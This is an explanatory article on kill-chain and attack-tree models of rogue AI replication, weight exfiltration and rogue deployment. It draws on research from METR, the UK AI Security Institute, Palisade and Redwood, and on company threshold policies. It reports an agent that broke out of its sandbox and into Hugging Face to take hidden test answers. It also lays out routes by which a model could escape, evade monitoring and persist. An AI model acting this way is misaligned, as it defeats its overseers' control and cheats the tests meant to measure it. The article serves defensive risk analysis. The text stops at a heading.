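# Kill-chain models of rogue AI replication and weight exfiltration

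## What is a kill chain, and what would it mean for an AI to escape and replicate?

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a sequence of stages. The attacker has to complete every stage in order, so each one gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. The term comes from the military, and computer security researchers adopted it in 2011. AI risk researchers now apply the same kind of model to a scenario that has not yet happened, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, sets up working copies of itself on machines elsewhere, and keeps them running while people try to shut them down.

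An AI would have to complete a series of separate tasks to escape and replicate, some of them expensive, because of what an AI model is and what it takes to run one. News reports tend to present this scenario as a single event, an "escape".

### What it takes to run a model

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces and the developer stores in files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access instead, so customers can send text to the model and receive text back without getting the files. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of those files out of the developer's systems, whether by people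 or by the model itself.

A model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. To make it act, engineers surround it with software called a harness. The harness reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it (open a file, run a program, fetch a web page) and gives the model the result as its next input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. A model set up like this is an agent, which Scientific American describes as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own.

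An agent's commands and its model usually run in different places. The commands run on whatever computer the harness controls, often a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine that limits the damage a bad command can do. The weights are in a data centre, on the processors that compute each reply. So an agent can run commands on a stranger's server in another country while its weights stay where they are.

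Those processors and the machines that house them are called compute, and a large model needs a lot of it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in total. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs all of its weights in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes, a single copy needs at least ten of them, wired closely together. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, ten chips cost $720 a day. These are round numbers, and real models can need more or less. A small model can run on a laptop, and anybody can copy it, but the copy is limited to a small model's abilities.

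Researchers use "replication" to mean that an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another machine. Moving the files to a disk is not enough. A working copy of a large model needs the files, suitable machines, and somebody to pay for those machines, knowingly or not, for as long as it runs. A computer worm, by contrast, is a short program that runs on almost any machine it reaches, at the expense of an owner who may never notice.

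### The kill chain of 2011

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, brought the kill chain into computer security in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). Their paper dealt with well-funded teams that spend years trying to get into company and government networks to steal secrets. Antivirus software had greatly reduced the risk from programs that spread by themselves, but it was much less effective against people who could study a target and change their tools.

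The analysts borrowed their structure from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The military calls this a chain because one deficiency anywhere interrupts the whole process. For an air force that is a warning about its own weak points, and the US Air Force did use the framework to look for gaps in its surveillance. Hutchins and colleagues turned the idea round. In their version the intruder is the one who has to keep the chain whole, and the defender looks for a place to cut it. They gave an intrusion seven stages:

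1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses targets and gathers information about them.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-access program into something harmless-looking, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package goes to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: that code plants a program that gives the intruder lasting access.
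6. Command and control: the planted program makes contact with the intruder, who can now operate the machine.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the whole effort was for, typically copying data out.

The central claim of the kill-chain model is that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". An intruder must complete all seven steps, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The model thus contradicts what had been the conventional wisdom, that intruders have a built-in advantage over defenders.

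In March 2009, for example, Lockheed Martin's incident team caught three emails with malicious attachments, which it judged to be part of the same campaign. The first two relied on a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The third, nearly three weeks later, relied on a PowerPoint flaw that neither the defenders nor Microsoft knew about, so the company had no patch to apply at the exploitation stage. Microsoft did not release one until May. But the intruders had reused a network address from the second attempt, and the program they meant to install was identical to the one in both earlier emails. The analysts had already analyzed those emails, and they stopped the third one at delivery.

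This example also shows what the claim depends on. The defenders could break the chain at delivery because the intruders had reused their tools. Hutchins and colleagues explain that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their work economical, and that defenders can exploit every repetition. Breaking the chain does not end a campaign, because these intruders try again and again, and the defender stays ahead only by adapting faster than they do. The claim that "one link is enough" therefore applies to a single attempt, and later writers have disputed how far it holds even there.

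The analysts also used the model for planning. They drew a grid with the seven stages down the side and six kinds of defensive action across the top (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), and listed in each cell the tools a company could use. An empty cell shows a gap in the defenses where the company might spend next.

They also read the chain backwards. If a defender detects an intruder at one stage, the earlier stages must already have succeeded. A company that first notices trouble when data is leaving has missed six opportunities to stop the attack. They criticize ordinary incident response for beginning only after exploitation, which guarantees that it comes late. They also recommend that defenders who block an attack early work out what it would have done next. Otherwise a new flaw or tool hidden in the later stages goes unnoticed, and it may return by a route nobody is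 watching.

### Four events that news reports confuse

In July 2026, AI "escape" went from a research topic to headline news. Scientific American reported that while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, an agent got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. Reports of other incidents followed within weeks. In response, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types for general readers: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have happened, while the other two remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may not be far off. Sourbut argues that without these distinctions people talk past each other, overreacting in some ways and underreacting in others.

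Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but calls the problem largely manageable, because defenders find and repair many of the weaknesses as soon as attackers do. An agent that breaks into a system sends commands to it and receives data back, but the agent's weights stay where they are.

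A breakout is an agent getting outside the test environment, or sandbox, that was meant to contain it. The weights stay where they were in this case too, because the sandbox held the computer that ran the agent's commands, not the weights. The developer's own processors still compute every step the agent takes, so the developer can end the episode by stopping the model, provided that somebody notices. The Hugging Face case was a breakout followed by a break-in, though the two need not go together. Of the incidents public by early August 2026, only that one involved a breakout, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

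In a full escape, the weights leave the developer's systems and a copy of the model runs on hardware the developer does not control, so switching off the original does not stop the copy. Of the four events, this is the only one that requires the weights to leave, and it is the one that kill-chain models of rogue AI are meant to describe. However, weights can leave without the AI escaping. If a rival company steals the files and runs the model as an obedient product, that is weight exfiltration and a serious crime, but the AI is still under human control.

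Infiltration from inside starts with access that somebody has already granted. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, and a model in that position could misuse its access without breaking into anything. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control, calls the result a "rogue deployment", meaning a model that runs without its developer's authorisation or oversight. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, published by Redwood, sorts possible disasters by whether they involve one. A rogue deployment can be external, with stolen weights running on outside hardware, or internal, with an AI running unmonitored in the developer's own data centre. In the internal form, the weights may be loaded onto another machine, but they never leave the company. The developer still controls the power supply but may not know there is anything to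 switch off.

Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who thought it risky to call such agents "rogue", since in Anthropic's case they had been doing what people told them to do. Sourbut leaves aside why systems misbehave, and the four types sort events only by what happened to the machines and the files, so they don't settle whether the word is right. An agent can break out of a sandbox while pursuing exactly the task it was given, as the OpenAI agent seems to have done.

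### The sequence in four stages

Full escape is too broad a category to guide prevention, because it combines several tasks that require different skills and face different defenders. The basic sequence has four stages. In the first, someone or something obtains the files containing the model's weights. The second is acquiring money and compute, meaning suitable machines and a way to keep paying for them or to use them at someone else's expense. In the third, copies of the model run on the new machines and can act from there. In the fourth, the copies survive after people have discovered them and are trying to remove them.

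Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem in nearly the same way when they built RepliBench, a set of tests for replication abilities. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues group these abilities into obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, replicating onto compute, and persisting there for long periods. They list resources before weights, but the order of these two matters little. A system could earn or steal money before or after it obtained the weights, as long as it had both before starting a copy.

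The first stage can also happen in more than one way. The model might copy out its own weights, or people might steal them. With an open-weight model, this stage is already complete because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

This sequence begins roughly where the Lockheed Martin kill chain ends. Copying data out of a network is the seventh stage of an intrusion, and if the data is a model's weights, it is also the first stage of replication. An outside thief would have to go through all seven intrusion stages to complete that first stage. A model already working in the developer's systems could skip several of them, including delivery and perhaps exploitation.

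The defenders also differ. In 2009 a single company was guarding its own network and could compare what it saw at different stages. An AI developer guards the model's weights, but later stages must be stopped by payment companies, firms that rent out computing power, and the owners of whatever machines the copies end up on. None of them sees the whole chain. The backward reading still applies. If investigators find a rogue copy running on an outside machine, the weights have already been stolen and the compute paid for. They can delete that copy without knowing how many others exist, and any other copy that still has the files and a machine could start copying itself again.

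## How have researchers divided the route into stages?

One way to divide the route is into four stages: getting the weights, acquiring money and compute, running copies, and surviving removal. Researchers have published several other divisions since 2023. These are mostly similar in the middle of the route but start at different points, and the starting point largely determines which defences are relevant.

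### Starting after the weights have left

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by online crime;
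- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more compute;
- set up its weights and harness on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Making money, buying compute and installing copies are successive stages, but a system needs to recognise failure throughout, because accounts get closed and websites change. METR's 2023 agents often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not overcome the difficulties they met.

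Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left exfiltration out of ARA because they wanted a threshold that would help to bound the risk even after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. In that situation the model has no need to escape, since it may already have access to its weights, and whoever holds them could retrain it to bring out its full abilities. To show that a model falls short of ARA, a developer therefore has to show that it would fail even if its weights were openly available, however secure the data centre is.

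The researchers worried that the harm would have no upper limit. A system that can pay for its own copies might run for years and have thousands or millions of copies, which could earn more money, improve their own software and possibly train stronger successors. The list does not include surviving a determined attempt at removal, although the ability to change strategy would help with that.

The definition also shaped METR's tests. Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks they considered easier than ARA, reasoning that any system capable of ARA could do most or all of them. Failing the tasks is therefore evidence that a system is not capable of ARA, but passing them does not settle whether it is.

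METR returned to the subject in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the model treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Including shutdown evasion moves the end of the chain, because a rogue replicator has to keep running despite people who want to switch it off. A system could meet the 2023 definition even if nobody was looking for it.

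### Dividing the route in order to test it

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, restores exfiltration as a stage, alongside obtaining resources, replication and persistence. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, treats obtaining money and compute as early stages and replication and persistence as later ones. The best models did better at the early stages. The tasks are simplified versions of real steps, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying compute from a cloud provider.

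The institute itself points out that a real system would have to complete these steps in sequence without being detected. Scores on separate tasks measure neither condition. Air and colleagues raise the same limitation, noting that RepliBench scores each ability separately and never requires a single run to connect them.

The institute's tests also don't match its definition of self-replication, which is models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". RepliBench measures whether a model can do the work when a tester sets the task, so even a perfect score would not show whether any model would start on its own.

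At the top level of their scheme, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research divide self-replication into propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, and capability, whether it would succeed if it tried. METR's testers had already made the same distinction in practice. When an agent refused a task in 2023, they overrode the refusal and let it continue because they were measuring capability, not propensity.

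Palisade then divides capability into hacking, which means getting control of another machine, and copying. Copying means transferring the weights, the harness and the prompt (the agent's written instructions) and getting the model to run. Without the prompt, the copy would have no task to continue. A test run counts as a success only if the new copy answers requests.

This scheme has no stage for getting money, because the agent takes over a machine instead of renting one. It also has no stage for getting weights out of a guarded company, because the agents started with the files. Air and colleagues did not have the weights of the Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested, so agents running on those models copied an open-weight model's files instead. The target machines had no layered defences, so the experiment did not test whether a copy could survive attempts to remove it.

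Palisade added a loop, which the other schemes leave implicit. In the 2011 kill chain for network intrusions, the attack is complete once the intruder reaches the objective at the seventh stage. Air and colleagues describe chain replication, in which the new copy attacks another machine and sets up another copy there, as some copies did in their tests. Defenders then have to disable every copy, because they can't contain them all at a single point.

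Air and colleagues apply their results to situations where people deliberately release a self-replicating agent and situations where an agent replicates on its own initiative. The agent's propensity to replicate is in doubt only in the second case, because in the first it needs no inclination of its own as long as it doesn't refuse the order.

### Starting inside the company

METR's 2023 definition covers only events in the outside world. Redwood Research instead begins with a model that its developer is still using, under whatever safety measures the developer applies. A rogue deployment, whether internal or external, runs without those measures.

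Redwood divides the route into two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are still working, which allows a rogue deployment to begin. The rogue deployment then causes a catastrophe. Redwood reserves the word "catastrophe" for the final harm, such as an AI or a group of people seizing power, so an escape from the data centre does not count as one by itself. On this view, the other schemes all describe the middle of a longer process, in which a copy running on a rented server is a means to a further end.

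Redwood divides the route there because the two steps differ in difficulty. Causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of work, unless the AI is far more capable than people, and every action gives the safety measures another chance to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment may take very few actions if the model already has access to its own weights and to compute, and afterwards nobody checks what it does. Redwood therefore expects an AI that is secretly working against its developer to try for a rogue deployment first.

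People, as well as the AI, could start an unauthorised run. An employee might do so for personal gain or out of carelessness. Hackers who break into the company but cannot get the weights out might run the model on the company's computers and use it remotely, which would give them most of the benefits of theft. An unauthorised run could use anything from a few processors for an hour to most of a data centre. Redwood takes even the small case seriously because an unmonitored model could use that hour to look for a way to keep running.

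Computer security also uses the threat matrix, which lists an attacker's goals as headings and puts the known techniques and countermeasures under each. A matrix for a rogue AI agent can treat the agent as an intelligent insider and use six headings: discovery (learning about its surroundings and who is watching), defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration, replication and persistence. The goals are only loosely ordered, and an agent could pursue several at once.

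Different parties are responsible for the countermeasures at different stages. During discovery and defence evasion, the developer can give an agent only the access its task needs, keep logs that it cannot alter and have people audit random samples of its work. At the resource acquisition stage, payment firms can check identities. The developer is responsible again for exfiltration, and can encrypt the weights and limit outgoing data. By the replication and persistence stages, the agent is on other people's machines, and the cloud companies that own many of them are the ones who could notice an unauthorised model and turn it off. They are much more likely to do this if they have agreed on a procedure with the developer beforehand.

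### The divisions compared

| Division | Where the chain starts | Where it ends | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA (Kinniment and colleagues) | The weights are already available; the system needs money | Self-improving copies on new machines | Exfiltration; surviving removal as a stage of its own |
| Rogue replication (METR, 2024, as Air and colleagues summarise it) | The agent acquires resources | The agent evades shutdown | Exfiltration |
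| RepliBench (UK AI Security Institute) | Obtaining weights and resources | Copies persist on their machines | Propensity; the links between stages |
| Hacking and copying (Air and colleagues) | The agent has the files and can reach a vulnerable machine | A working copy, which may attack the next machine | Exfiltration from a guarded developer; money; surviving removal |
| Rogue deployment (Redwood Research) | A model or a person gets round the safety measures | A catastrophe | Money; the separate steps of copying |
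| Threat matrix | An agent inside the developer's systems studies its surroundings | Persistence | How the agent came to have harmful goals |

Some of these omissions are harmless choices about scope. Palisade tested whether a model could hack and copy itself in one run, and a stage for obtaining money would only have complicated the experiment. The omissions mislead readers who apply a result from one scheme to another. The claim that "models can self-replicate" has been true under Palisade's division since May 2026, but under RepliBench's a model would also have to exfiltrate guarded weights and persist afterwards, which Palisade did not test.

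### Why the starting point matters for defence

Redwood thinks that limiting how much data can leave a developer's data centre might make exfiltration easy to detect, because a large model's weights are very big files. This could be an important defence when the chain begins with guarded weights. It does not help against an internal rogue deployment, an open-weight model, or a system of the kind METR defined in 2023, whose weights are already out.

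According to Redwood, an internal rogue deployment may be much harder to prevent than an external one, but the developer knows where the data centre is and can reliably, if expensively, shut the whole thing down. If copies are running outside, nobody may know where they are. Redwood suspects that the internal form could be the bigger problem, mostly because Redwood is optimistic about simple measures against exfiltration. It adds that much depends on whether AI systems doing research inside the company need direct access to the weights. If they don't, the easiest way to start an internal rogue deployment disappears.

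Identity checks at banks and cloud companies are similarly limited. They hinder a system that has to earn money and rent machines, but not one that breaks into machines, as the agents in Palisade's experiment did. Routine repair of software flaws would stop that kind of system, but this is up to each machine's owner, who may never have heard of the model.

Developers can also try to reduce a model's propensity to replicate by training it to refuse. This helps somewhat while the developer controls how the model runs. With open-weight models, as the UK AI Security Institute observes, basic techniques can easily remove trained-in refusals, and the developer cannot restore them because it no longer hosts the weights. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. This is close to METR's original argument for leaving exfiltration out, which is that once someone else has the weights, the only safe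 assumption is that somebody will use all of the model's abilities.

The best scheme therefore depends on its purpose. A company deciding how to guard an unreleased model will find schemes that begin inside its own systems useful. A government worried about open-weight models needs one that begins with the weights already public, because the earlier stages are over.

### Replication as a company threshold

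AI companies publish policies that commit them to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model's abilities have crossed a stated threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's original policy made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes stronger security for the weights and stronger measures against misuse. ARA describes what a model could do once its weights were out, so the weights of a model capable of ARA need better protection. The company could therefore use a test of the later stages to decide how strongly to guard against the earliest one.

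In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer trigger the safeguards automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had adopted the replication threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities at the levels it first considered did not require ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly speed up AI development, because such advances might outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks.

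*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the 2024 version contained nothing about self-exfiltration, models that scheme against their developers, or controlling such models, apart from a note in parentheses that autonomous replication may warrant attention. The original had set a goal of containment, which covers a model copying itself out as well as people stealing it, while the replacement dealt only with security against theft. The critique concedes that even the old policy did not really apply containment at the ASL-3 level, so the practical loss was smaller than the change of wording suggests.

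A second dispute concerned how Anthropic had tested for the old threshold. It used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, instead of the replication tasks that the policy had originally listed. The warning line was an overall success rate of at least 50%, and a model needed at least one success in ten attempts for a task to count. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy, but that the five tasks may have been a poor warning sign. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on the policy's web page that it replaced the listed tasks, which it calls placeholders, and that one reading of the old policy would have required a formal update first. It considers the new tests stronger.

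Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed replication from the thresholds altogether. It has not come back. The current version is 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds:

- help with making known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- help with developing novel ones;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings;
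- automated research and development in key fields, including AI itself.

Anthropic has published two general reasons for the rewrite, neither of them about replication. The old policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Anthropic gives no separate reason in the changelog for dropping replication.

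The threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same risks. It applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first within AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors. It had already written in its May 2025 changelog that the threats it associated with automated research generally depended on sabotage within the company, not on stolen weights. In Redwood's terms, Anthropic's focus has moved from models that escape to models that misbehave without escaping. The policy still calls for protecting the weights from theft, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models. But no threshold now depends on whether a model could keep itself running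 after it escaped.

GovAI partly defends the rewrite because it thinks being honest about a company's constraints is better than making commitments the company wouldn't keep. It says its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. This is a fair answer to complaints about broken promises, but it doesn't address the narrower objection that Anthropic stopped using replication as a threshold just as models were getting better at it. Palisade's demonstration came out less than three months after version 3.0.

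In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* and placed autonomous replication and adaptation in a new group of "research" categories, which do not hold up a release. If a model passes the threshold in a "tracked" category, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presents the change as an addition to the list of risks that OpenAI studies. Air and colleagues describe it as a demotion, because replication previously belonged to a tracked category.

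OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the research categories could pose risks of severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria" for tracking. The company was still developing threat models and tests for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability is tracked only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The Decoder describes the research categories as areas with limited understanding or insufficient methods of evaluation, which suggests that measurability was a large part of the problem. If so, OpenAI's reason for not tracking them has become weaker, because Palisade has since measured hacking and copying in a single run, though nobody has measured the whole route that way.

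OpenAI's rules still cover part of the route. Cybersecurity is a tracked category, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that a "high" rating there brings security controls, safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale use inside the company, probably safeguards against misaligned models. Skill at hacking, one half of Palisade's division, could therefore trigger protections, but a model's skill at copying itself would not trigger any. The same critique notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the higher, "critical" level.

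That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also disclosed that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Every kind of threshold is vulnerable to this problem, since a company that underestimates an ability will not apply the corresponding safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

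OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, comes closer to a replication threshold. It divides loss of control into three tiers. One example for the highest tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". The same tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects and can evade monitoring. A system that could spread across poorly defended machines but was otherwise unremarkable would not fit that description. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

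## When does blocking one stage stop the whole chain?

In the 2011 kill-chain model of Hutchins and colleagues, blocking any one stage stops a single attempt. But an AI system trying to replicate may get many attempts and have several ways to complete the same stage. Elementary probability shows how much this matters and which blocks are worth having.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker completes the first stage, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is complete, and so on. For a chain of four stages, the chance of completing all of them is

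P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each factor is the chance of completing that stage given that every earlier stage has succeeded. With the factors defined this way, the formula is exact. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI-assisted hacking and point out that it is the chain rule of probability.

This allows one try per stage. Suppose instead that the attacker can try n times at no cost, and that each try succeeds with probability p whatever happened on the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

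1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Free tries are the worst case for the defender. Now suppose the defender catches each failed try with probability d, and that catching the attacker ends the attack. A try can succeed (probability p), fail and lead to capture (probability (1 − p)d), or fail without anyone noticing, in which case the attacker simply tries again. Only success and capture end the contest, so the chance that it ends in success is

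p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is zero, this equals 1, because an attacker who is never caught and never gives up will eventually get through, however small p is.

In this invented example, an attacker faces four stages and has a 50% chance of success on each try. The numbers are not estimates of any real system.

| Situation | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| One try at each stage | 6% |
| Ten free tries at each stage | over 99% |
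| Ten free tries at each stage, but the defender holds one stage to 1% per try | about 10% |
| The same, but the attacker finds a route that skips the held stage | over 99% |
| Ten tries, but every failure sends the attacker back to the first stage | 48% |
| Unlimited tries, but the defender catches half of all failures at every stage | 20% |

Consider an attacker that must pass four independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker that has to start over after any failure gets through less than half the time in ten attempts at the whole chain, but one that keeps its progress and can try each stage ten times almost always gets through. When retries are possible, holding one stage to a 1% chance of success provides nearly all the protection, because the other three stages barely slow the attacker down. Blocking that stage is useless if the attacker can bypass it.

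It is hard to say how large n might be. Anterola and colleagues note that automated attacks running at machine speed could let one actor launch orders of magnitude more attempts than human attackers do. Attempts also add up across systems and developers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that once society is vulnerable to losing control of AI, "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a triggering event is zero.

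The retry formula can overstate an attacker's chance of success because tries are not always independent. A 1% chance of success might mean that one lock in a hundred has a flaw the attacker can use. If the lock it faces has no flaw, every try fails. But an attacker that learns from its failures does better than the formula predicts.

### Four tests of a choke point

A choke point is a stage where a block stops every workable route, and where some defender can in practice impose the block. The arithmetic suggests four tests for whether a stage qualifies:

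- Every route passes through it.
- An identifiable party controls it.
- Attempts are visible to that party.
- The block holds under repeated attempts.

Blocking one stage stops the whole chain only if every route passes through that stage. Blocking weight exfiltration, for instance, doesn't stop an open-weight model from replicating, because its weights are already public and the stage can be skipped.

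A stage can be necessary even if nobody can block it, so whether defenders can block it needs a separate test. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists six conditions that must all hold before an AI far more intelligent than people causes a global catastrophe, so removing any one of them would prevent it. One condition is that containment fails, which developers can work to prevent. Another is that such an AI is possible at all, which no defender can change. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

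Visibility and resistance to repeated attempts can partly make up for each other. Suppose the defender holds the attacker's chance of passing a stage to 1% per try. If nobody watches the stage, an attacker who can make 500 tries gets through 99% of the time, so the low success rate only delays a patient attacker. If the defender catches 1% of failures, the chance of success before capture is about 50%, and if the defender catches half of them, it falls to 2%. The result depends on how large d, the chance of catching a failed try, is compared with p, the chance that a try succeeds.

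Under the capture formula, the defender can end an attack by detecting it once. This is a reasonable assumption for a single agent on its developer's own machines. But if several copies are running on different machines, catching one does not stop the others, so the formula overstates the defender's chance of stopping the attack.

### Attack trees and cut sets

A kill chain describes only one route, so it is poorly suited to checking whether every route passes through a given stage. Security engineers use attack trees for this. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a locked safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top, and the ways of achieving it branch out below. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. These are OR branches because any one of them is enough. Learning the combination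 by eavesdropping is an AND branch because the burglar must both get the owner to say it and be listening at the time.

The analyst then assigns a value to each step at the bottom and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND branch costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, so that the bribe cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar could hire thugs and threaten someone instead.

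Schneier drew the same lesson from PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, though an attacker could record what they typed far more easily than break the encryption. He compared lengthening the keys to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

Probabilities work in a similar way. Anterola and colleagues give the formula for an intruder who can get in either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw:

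1 − (1 − p for deception) × (1 − p for the flaw)

A second method of completing a stage helps the attacker in the same way as a second attempt, and the formula is the same. If each method has an independent 50% chance of working, the attacker has a 75% chance of completing the stage.

Engineers study accidents with fault trees, which are closely related to attack trees. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. In a fault tree, a cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the outcome at the top. In the example in *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a fire and a locked door form a cut set. Despite its name, a cut set in an attack tree is a way for the attacker to succeed, not a set of defences. A cut set is minimal if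 it contains no unnecessary steps. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) calls a minimal cut set a minimal attack.

To stop the attacker, a defender has to block at least one step in every minimal cut set. Blocking a single step is enough only if that step belongs to all of the sets, meaning that every route passes through it.

In a simplified tree for replication, the weights can come from a model that copies itself out, from human thieves, or from a public download. The machines can be rented or broken into. That makes six combinations, each of which also requires running the copies and keeping them alive. No single method of getting weights or machines appears in all six, so stopping all human thieves, for example, still leaves four. Every combination requires getting the weights, but defenders would have to block all three methods to stop that stage. A stage with several methods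 can therefore be a choke point only if one defence, or several defences run by one defender, covers every method.

The answer also depends on the goal at the top of the tree. If that goal is for one particular guarded model to escape, downloading an open-weight model doesn't achieve it, so a good defence at the developer covers much more of the tree.

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier recommends passing it to other people over several months to add what is missing, and concedes that an attack may still be overlooked. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly note that a total risk estimate is a lower bound if analysts have modelled only some of the scenarios. They consider complete coverage especially hard for loss of control, which has no historical cases to learn from. So a step that appears in every known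 cut set is a good candidate for a choke point, but nobody can rule out another route.

### Do real attacks follow a chain?

The product formula requires the attacker to complete every stage, but the stages can come in any order as long as each probability is conditional on whatever came before. This partly answers the common complaint that real attackers double back, work on several things at once and change plans. An ordinary AND branch has no fixed order either. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* notes that researchers have added a sequential AND branch for cases where order matters, and other extensions to represent defences.

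The more serious problem is that a calculation with a fixed p and n doesn't account for how both sides change during the attack. Jackson and colleagues criticise most current risk models for showing one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, when an attack can last for weeks while each side responds to the other. The calculation also leaves out that replication can loop, as it did in the experiment by Air and colleagues, so that each new copy is another attacker.

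Change can also favour the defender. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same intruders over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of a malicious file and, by studying it, discovered a software flaw they had no protection against. In March the intruders delivered their file in a new way that got past the earlier block, but they reused the flaw, which the defenders had since covered. By June the defenders had protections at every stage from when the intruders prepared the file to when they controlled the machine remotely. Each attempt made the next one harder, which is the reverse of what the formula for free tries assumes.

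Modellers can include such responses in the calculation, but each one adds more numbers to estimate. As an alternative, Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping the models simple and updating them often, though participants in their workshop doubted that the field has the resources for frequent updates.

The 2011 model also fits insiders badly, because defences against getting in don't stop an employee or an AI agent already working inside the company. A company that copied the 2011 list of stages would therefore overestimate how many chances it has to stop its own AI models. The problem is more with this list than with using stages in general, and Hutchins and colleagues cite two 2009 papers that apply phase models to insiders.

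### When every stage gets easier at once

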